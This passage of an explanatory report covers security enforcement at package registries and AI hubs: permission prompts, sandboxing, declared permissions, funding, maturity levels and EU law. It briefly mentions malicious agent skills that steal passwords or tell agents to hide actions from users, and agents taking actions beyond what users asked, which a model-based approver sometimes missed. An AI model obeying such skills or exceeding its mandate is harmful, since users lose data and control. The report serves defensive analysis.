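Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of an agent's requests are presumably harmless, and a careful user would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users approve without reading. But anyone who approves nearly every request will find it hard to stay alert for the dangerous one.

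Developers will probably treat npm's script approvals in the same way. Noelle Murata, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, expects people to click through the prompts or use the approve-all command, which Checkmarx calls very dangerous. The approval tool also gives developers little help, because it shows the command a script runs but not which files the script reads or whether it contacts the network. Gooding reports a proposal to add this information.

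Warnings can work if they are rare and specific. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. But they continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about encryption certificates, and those warnings often had harmless causes. They continued past only 33% of Firefox's certificate warnings, which had a different design.

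Agents should therefore ask for permission to do very few things. The calendar skill should ask before it emails strangers, but not every time it reads the user's meetings. A question such as "Send these notes to an address you have never contacted?" is much easier to answer than one that displays a long command.

### Whether sandboxes and declared permissions work

A sandbox can make most permission prompts unnecessary by limiting which files an agent's commands can change and which sites they can contact. The agent can then run commands without asking, as long as they stay within those limits. Anthropic found that sandboxing Claude Code's commands reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but this figure doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

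A sandbox that restricts only changes to files still lets a malicious skill read passwords and, if the network is open, send them out. A sandbox needs to restrict both file reads and network access, but users soon run into the network limits because ordinary work involves downloading packages and reading web pages. Allowing a large site such as GitHub solves that problem but also gives an attacker somewhere to send stolen data. The August worm sent its victims' secrets to public GitHub repositories.

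Anthropic has also tried having a language model approve or block actions in place of the user. In its tests, this system wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, though 52 cases are too few for a precise rate. The system may well be better than a tired person clicking "yes", but it isn't good enough to replace a sandbox.

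Declared permissions work only if software enforces them. A publisher can declare that a skill uses only the calendar, but the declaration has no effect if the agent still gives the skill a command line. Publishers also tend to request more permissions than they need. In an earlier study of 940 Android apps, Felt and colleagues found that about a third requested permissions they didn't use. Most of those developers had probably just misunderstood which permissions their apps needed.

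A hub can discourage this by making it easier to publish a skill with few permissions. ClawHub could let a new skill read only its own folder by default, and ask the publisher to add and explain any other permission. Its scanners could then compare the listed permissions with the skill's instructions, and its search could rank skills with fewer permissions above others that do the same job. OpenClaw would have to enforce the permissions on the user's machine, which should be feasible because the same project runs the hub and the agent.

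Updates also need a safe default. When a new version of a Chrome extension requests significantly broader permissions, the browser disables the extension until the user accepts them. An agent could do better by running the old version of a skill until the user decides. For example, a calendar skill could still list the week's meetings while the user considers whether to let the new version run commands.

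## Dividing enforcement between the community and the operator

Safe defaults only help if someone checks that they work. In May 2026, a contributor to Nx, a popular build tool, installed a malicious package 77 minutes after it appeared. The project had set a seven-day cooldown, but its version of pnpm was too old to support the setting. Credentials stolen in the attack helped attackers publish a malicious version of an Nx editor extension a week later. In *Unfinished Work in Package Security*, Nesbitt (2026) counts such checks among the many security tasks that each user still has to do alone.

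A hub's operator has to decide which of these tasks to leave to users, which to ask volunteers and outside researchers to do, and which to pay its own staff to do.

### Four ways to share the work

PyPI lets people publish without review. Outside researchers and users find most of the malware, and a few administrators make the final decisions. According to the Python Software Foundation's *Announcing the PSF Security Roadmap for Python and PyPI* (2026), multiple trusted reporters must now report the same project before PyPI quarantines it automatically. The foundation plans to add a "Malware Triager" role for people who handle reports but have no other administrator powers.

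At npm, GitHub's employees write the rules, run the scanner and remove packages, though outside researchers also look for malware. GitHub can also change npm without anyone else's agreement. For example, Hopper (2026) reports in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* that npm already offers staged publishing, while PyPI's version depends on a proposed Python standard that dates from 2022 and was still collecting feedback in May 2026.

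Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, reviews software before including it. A volunteer prepares each program, and a small team checks every new package, mainly for licensing and technical problems. New versions normally wait several days in an "unstable" collection before moving to a testing collection, which eventually becomes the next stable release. This process takes a lot of volunteer time and keeps the catalogue small. Debian's current release has about 70,000 packages. PyPI has an estimated 717,000, according to *Open Source Package Ecosystem* (2025), published on the website of Michael Winser, who co-founded the security fund Alpha-Omega.

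Even Debian's volunteers can't study every line of every update. In 2024, someone who had spent about two years winning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool, hid a back door in it. The back door was in Debian's unstable and testing collections for about a month before Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating unusually slow logins. Debian's review had missed it, but the long wait before packages enter the stable release kept it from reaching most Debian users.

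Directories such as SkillsMP and skills.rest only list skills from public GitHub repositories, and Liu and colleagues found that neither directory vetted the skills it listed. This leaves nearly all enforcement to researchers, users and GitHub. A directory can stop listing a malicious skill but can't delete it. GitHub can delete the repository but may not know which directories have sent people there. SkillsMP grew from 73,193 skills in January 2026 to more than 20 times as many by June, far more than its operator could review by hand.

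| Arrangement | Who does the work | Speed | Coverage | Cost to the operator | Fairness to publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publishing (PyPI) | Researchers, users and a few administrators | 92% of reports handled within a day in 2025 | Wide, but depends on what outsiders choose to scan | Low; grants pay for much of the security work | Anyone can publish; few people can settle a dispute |
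| Company-run registry (npm) | Employees, with help from researchers | From about two hours to more than two years | Automatic scan of new uploads | High; GitHub pays | Anyone can publish; the company decides alone |
| Review before inclusion (Debian) | Volunteer packagers and reviewers | Days to months before users get a new package | Every new package, but not every line of later updates | Little money, much volunteer time | Newcomers need an established member to sponsor them |
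| Directory of links (SkillsMP) | Researchers, users and the code's host | Unknown; some malicious skills may have stayed listed for three months | Little or none | Almost nothing | Authors may not know they are listed |

Hugging Face and ClawHub get too many uploads to review every one, as Debian does. But either could keep a small reviewed collection with a waiting period, and agents could install skills only from that collection unless the user chose otherwise. Experimental skills would still be available to people who looked for them.

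### Who finds attacks and who can stop them

Outsiders found many of the best-known attacks on AI hubs. Koi uncovered the ClawHavoc campaign in an audit, and HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter. On PyPI, users alerted administrators to the LiteLLM attack. None of these outsiders could stop the downloads themselves.

Published cases probably exaggerate the share of malware that outsiders catch, because researchers publicise what they find, while hubs rarely announce the malware they block at upload. ClawHub's own system rated 206 skills malicious at the end of May, and Unit 42's search for skills the system had missed found five. The system surely missed more than that, but the comparison shows how much an operator can catch without attracting attention.

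Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills and reported them privately, with evidence, before publishing *Do Not Mention This to the User*. By the time they submitted the paper, 147 had been removed, and the other ten followed later. Private reports from outsiders can evidently get malicious skills taken down, even from directories that do no vetting of their own.

The removals only weakly confirm that all 157 skills were malicious, although the paper treats them as independent confirmation. A directory with tens of thousands of skills loses almost nothing by dropping one that a researcher has called malware. The final count also includes skills that a directory had only stopped listing, whose files may still be on GitHub. The paper gives no removal times.

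One argument for community enforcement is that users know their own projects and fields. A project's regular users can quickly recognise a strange release, and an accountant may notice that a tax skill recommends a bad investment, which a malware scanner would never check. But people look mostly at popular uploads. Most of ClawHub's listings have no stars or comments, and the package function-flag stayed on npm for over two years before anyone got it removed.

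Communities can also give rules more legitimacy. PyPI's policy on which projects may stay came out of a public process, so a publisher who dislikes a decision can at least see where the rule came from and argue for changing it. This case for community involvement is weaker if a handful of people do much of the work, as in the first months of PyPI's reporting system.

Only a hub's operator can block a download everywhere at once, revoke tokens and check whether several accounts log in from the same address. The operator can also keep a report confidential until it has acted on it. A hub can use confidentiality to delay, but publicity doesn't guarantee speed either, as ClawHub responded slowly to the skill that JFrog disclosed. A hub should keep a malware report private until it blocks the upload, or for a few days at most, and then publish a record of what it did.

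Hugging Face ruled inconsistently on models that imitate presidents singing, even though central decisions should be more consistent than a crowd's. A public log of decisions would help more than centralisation alone, because moderators could look up earlier cases and outsiders could point out contradictions.

Concentrating power in one operator also makes that operator a more attractive target. PyPI's second outside audit produced 14 findings, two of them serious, according to Larson. One serious flaw let ordinary members of an organisation invite new owners. The Python Software Foundation now wants installers to reject altered files even if an attacker controls PyPI, and plans to rehearse restoring the registry after a break-in.

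A sensible division lets outsiders with a good track record take quick, reversible steps, such as quarantining a new skill, and leaves permanent steps, such as deleting the skill or banning its publisher, to staff. Content rules benefit from public discussion because they involve value judgments, but someone on duty needs to be able to revoke a stolen publishing token.

### The people and money behind enforcement

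PyPI had no dedicated safety engineer until Amazon Web Services gave $144,000 over one year for the role and other improvements (PyPI, 2023). Hopper's May 2026 description of the safety team as one person is now out of date. In November, the Python Software Foundation's *Announcing new Security Developer at the PSF* (2026) introduced Brett Smith as the third member of its security team, alongside Seth Larson and Mike Fiedler. Fiedler's role is dedicated to PyPI, while the others also handle flaws in Python itself.

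The extra help is badly needed, since the amount of malware published on and removed from PyPI has risen 60% in a year. The Python Software Foundation has also hired an infrastructure engineer, which gives it more cover for on-call shifts (*Joshua Mcshannon Joins the PSF as Infrastructure Engineer*, 2026).

Malware is only part of a registry's workload. In 2025, PyPI resolved 2,221 account recovery requests and handled more than 500 requests about project names, which together outnumbered the roughly 2,000 malware reports. The name requests once had a nine-month backlog, but the average wait for a first look is now under a week. An AI hub that budgets only for malware will probably leave honest users locked out of their accounts.

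Anthropic pays for the new security position. It has committed $1.5 million to the foundation over two years, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*. The plans include tools that automatically review every upload to PyPI. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund that has awarded more than $20 million since 2022, supports Larson's and Fiedler's positions. PyCon US's *Sponsor Presentations* page lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Citi, Anthropic and OpenAI as the fund's backers.

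AI companies have good reason to contribute, because their coding agents account for much of the growth in downloads. But a registry still needs someone on duty after a grant expires. OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) reports that the typical registry team has two or three people and that downloads grow by 30 to 50% a year while funding stays flat. The companies on OpenSSF's governing board say they intend to become paying customers.

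Charging for downloads is difficult. In Alpha-Omega's *The Economics of Package Registries and Why It Matters*, Winser argues that companies would avoid bandwidth charges by keeping their own copies, and that charging maintainers could drive them to weaker registries. Heavy users are easy to find, though. At Maven Central, the main registry for Java, 1% of IP addresses accounted for 83% of traffic, according to Assured (2025).

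Better enforcement would cost much less than running a large registry. *Open Source Package Ecosystem* estimates that a team responding to incidents around the clock would cost $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Slashdot's *Open Source Registries Don't Have Enough Money To Implement Basic Security* reports a separate estimate by Winser that running a registry the size of crates.io, Rust's package registry, would cost $5 million to $8 million a year, excluding most bandwidth costs.

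The companies that run hubs disclose much less about their staff. *Open Source Package Ecosystem* estimates that ten people work on npm, but that is an outsider's figure and covers the whole registry, not just security. Hugging Face's moderation page mentions a moderation team but doesn't give its size. OpenClaw publishes its scanning software and a dataset of results, so outsiders know far more about how ClawHub scans skills than about how many people answer reports.

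### Security companies that scan hubs and sell protection

Some of the companies that scan uploads for hubs, such as Protect AI and JFrog, also sell scanning to businesses. Partnering with them gives hubs expertise they could not easily afford, and the prospect of publicity encourages security companies to look for attacks without being asked.

The same companies benefit when the danger looks large. Snyk's exaggerated headline about malicious skills is one example. Sonatype, a security vendor that also runs Maven Central, reports 1.8 million malicious packages so far in 2026. OpenSSF cites this count and says the packages require human analysis and removal. At one minute each, that would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. Teams of two or three people can't have done this, so software must have handled most of the packages, or nobody examined them.

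Databricks counted about 5,400 malicious npm packages in eleven months, less than a three-hundredth of Sonatype's count. Sonatype covers more registries, but that explains little of the gap, because *Open Source Package Ecosystem* puts npm's share of all detected malware at 98.5%. Sonatype probably uses a much broader definition of malware. Neither count shows how many packages a person had to examine, which an operator needs to know to plan its staffing.

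Commercial interest doesn't always distort the facts. Socket sells a firewall against malicious packages, but the page where it advertised the firewall also reported PyPI's faster removals, under the words "From Months to Minutes". If Socket had only wanted to frighten customers, it would have left the improvement out.

A less visible conflict of interest is that a vendor can sell earlier protection by blocking a package for its customers on Monday and telling the registry on Tuesday. The sources reviewed here contain no evidence that any vendor does this, but a hub can prevent it by requiring its partners to report confirmed malware to the hub no later than they warn customers. The hub should also test its partners' scanners with samples the partners haven't seen, and publish each partner's false alarms. Even a large vendor's verdict should be easy to reverse, as Amazon Inspector's withdrawn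 reports show.

### Maturity levels for package repositories

Hubs can compare their protections with a public checklist, *Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024), which sets out four levels of security from 0 (very little) to 3 (advanced). Cable and Steindler wrote it for an OpenSSF working group, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, where Cable worked, helped publish it. The levels, which CISA (2024) describes as voluntary, cover accounts, publishing rights, general capabilities and command-line tools. The table gives examples from the first three.

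| Level | Accounts | Publishing rights | General capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offer two-factor login | Offer tokens limited to chosen packages | Take steps against typosquatting |
| 2 | Require two-factor login for critical packages | Separate the right to publish from the right to manage users | Detect malware, accept reports and prevent reuse of a deleted name and version |
| 3 | Require two-factor login for all maintainers, and a phishing-resistant kind for critical packages | Issue short-lived tokens and revoke leaked ones automatically | Publish machine-readable advisories about malicious packages |

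*Open Source Package Ecosystem* gives both PyPI and npm a 3 for accounts and a 2 for everything else. The 3 seems high, because npm requires two-factor login only for maintainers of high-impact packages, and PyPI still accepts codes from phone apps, though it now adds an email check.

Hugging Face would score very unevenly. Its short-lived tokens and automatic revocation of leaked ones are level 3 features, but optional two-factor login keeps it at level 1 for accounts. In September 2025, strangers could still take over deleted names, so it also failed a level 2 requirement. Fixing these two weaknesses would help Hugging Face's users more than adding another advanced feature.

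The levels don't measure how quickly anyone responds, so a registry could meet every requirement and have nobody on duty at weekends. The document is still marked version 0.1 and is designed for packages, so it has no requirements for hidden behaviour in models or malicious instructions in skills.

### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act says more about how a host should treat the people involved. It has applied in full since 17 February 2024. A disputed upload goes through these steps:

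1. Anyone can send the host an electronic notice about content they consider illegal.
2. The host must decide promptly and without bias, and tell the person who sent the notice what it decided.
3. If the host restricts the upload, it must give the publisher its reasons. These include the facts, the law or rule involved, any use of automation and the ways to appeal.
4. The publisher, or the person who sent the notice, has at least six months to complain to the host free of charge. The host can't leave the answer entirely to software.
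5. Either can take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision doesn't bind the host.

The publisher's right to be given reasons and to appeal also applies when content breaks only the host's own rules, such as a ban on security-testing tools. The right covers reduced visibility as well as removal, so Hugging Face should give the publisher its reasons when it deliberately keeps a model out of its trending list.

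The last two steps don't apply to companies with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Hugging Face is too large for this exemption, but ClawHub may qualify, depending on who legally operates it. The Act may not cover PyPI at all, because it applies to services normally provided for payment.

Giving reasons need not slow down the response to malware, since the host can block the upload and send the explanation at the same time. The explanation also doesn't have to reveal how the host's scanner works. For example, "Version 2.1 sends your users' passwords to an unknown server" shows an honest maintainer what to investigate without giving an attacker new information.

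OpenClaw already lets ClawHub's moderators lift a hold after a false positive, and banned users can ask for a review by email. Its policy sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't guarantee a different reviewer. A different reviewer matters because people are slow to see their own mistakes. PyPI's planned triagers could make it easier to provide one, because a triager could decide a case and an administrator could hear the appeal.

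### How far the Cyber Resilience Act reaches

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says most of its other provisions apply from 11 December 2027.

Manufacturers must now report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the products' security. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives the deadlines. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a flaw, or a month after the 72-hour notification for an incident.

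Hosting a product on an open repository doesn't in itself count as placing it on the market, according to Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A registry therefore doesn't take on a manufacturer's duties for every package it stores. But it may be an "open-source software steward", a category with lighter duties for organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2026) says such support can include hosting source code and development platforms.

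The Act ties steward status to sustained support for specific products, so storing a stranger's package is probably not enough to qualify. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the European Commission's final guidance did not exempt organisations that give only incidental support, so some doubt remains. The guidance, published on 27 July, is not legally binding (Fermigier, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*).

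Stewards must report problems in a product only to the extent that they help develop it. The Python Software Foundation would therefore probably have to report problems in Python itself, but not in a hijacked library on PyPI. Similarly, Hugging Face might have to report problems in its Transformers library, but not a stranger's malicious model. If attackers hijacked a commercial product's official package today, the manufacturer would probably have to report it, but the registry that distributed the malware might not.

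### Figures that hubs should publish

None of these standards gives users a simple way to compare how well hubs enforce their rules, but a short set of annual figures would. In this table, "none found" means the operator does not appear to publish the figure.

| Figure | PyPI | npm | Hugging Face | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware reports in a year | More than 2,800, to May 2026 | None found | None found | None found |
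| Reports handled within 24 hours | 92% in 2025 | None found | None found | None found |
| Time from upload to block | Major incidents only; 2 hours 32 minutes for LiteLLM | None found; about 2 hours for the 18 phished packages, by an outside account | None found | None found |
| Blocks later lifted | 1 of about 140 quarantines, August to December 2024 | None found | None found | None found |
| Uploads the hub's scanners rate malicious | None found | None found | Results for each file, but no total | 206 of 67,453 skills, May 2026 |
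| Users with phishing-resistant login | More than 52% of active users in 2025 | None found | None found | None found |
| Security staff | 3, one of them dedicated to PyPI | None found; about 10 for the whole registry, by an outside estimate | None found | None found |

An empty cell doesn't mean poor performance. npm may well remove most malware faster than PyPI, but outsiders can't check. Alpha-Omega gives a median removal time of nearly 39 hours across registries from 2019 to early 2025. That figure must largely reflect npm if npm had 98.5% of the malware. Alpha-Omega doesn't specify whether the time is measured from the upload or from the first report.

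PyPI's figures are also incomplete. The Python Software Foundation has promised to publish how many responses to malware are automatic and how many are manual, but PyPI should also report how often it reverses each kind of response. Hugging Face and ClawHub could start by reporting the time from upload to block, since they already record upload times and would only need to add the time of each block.
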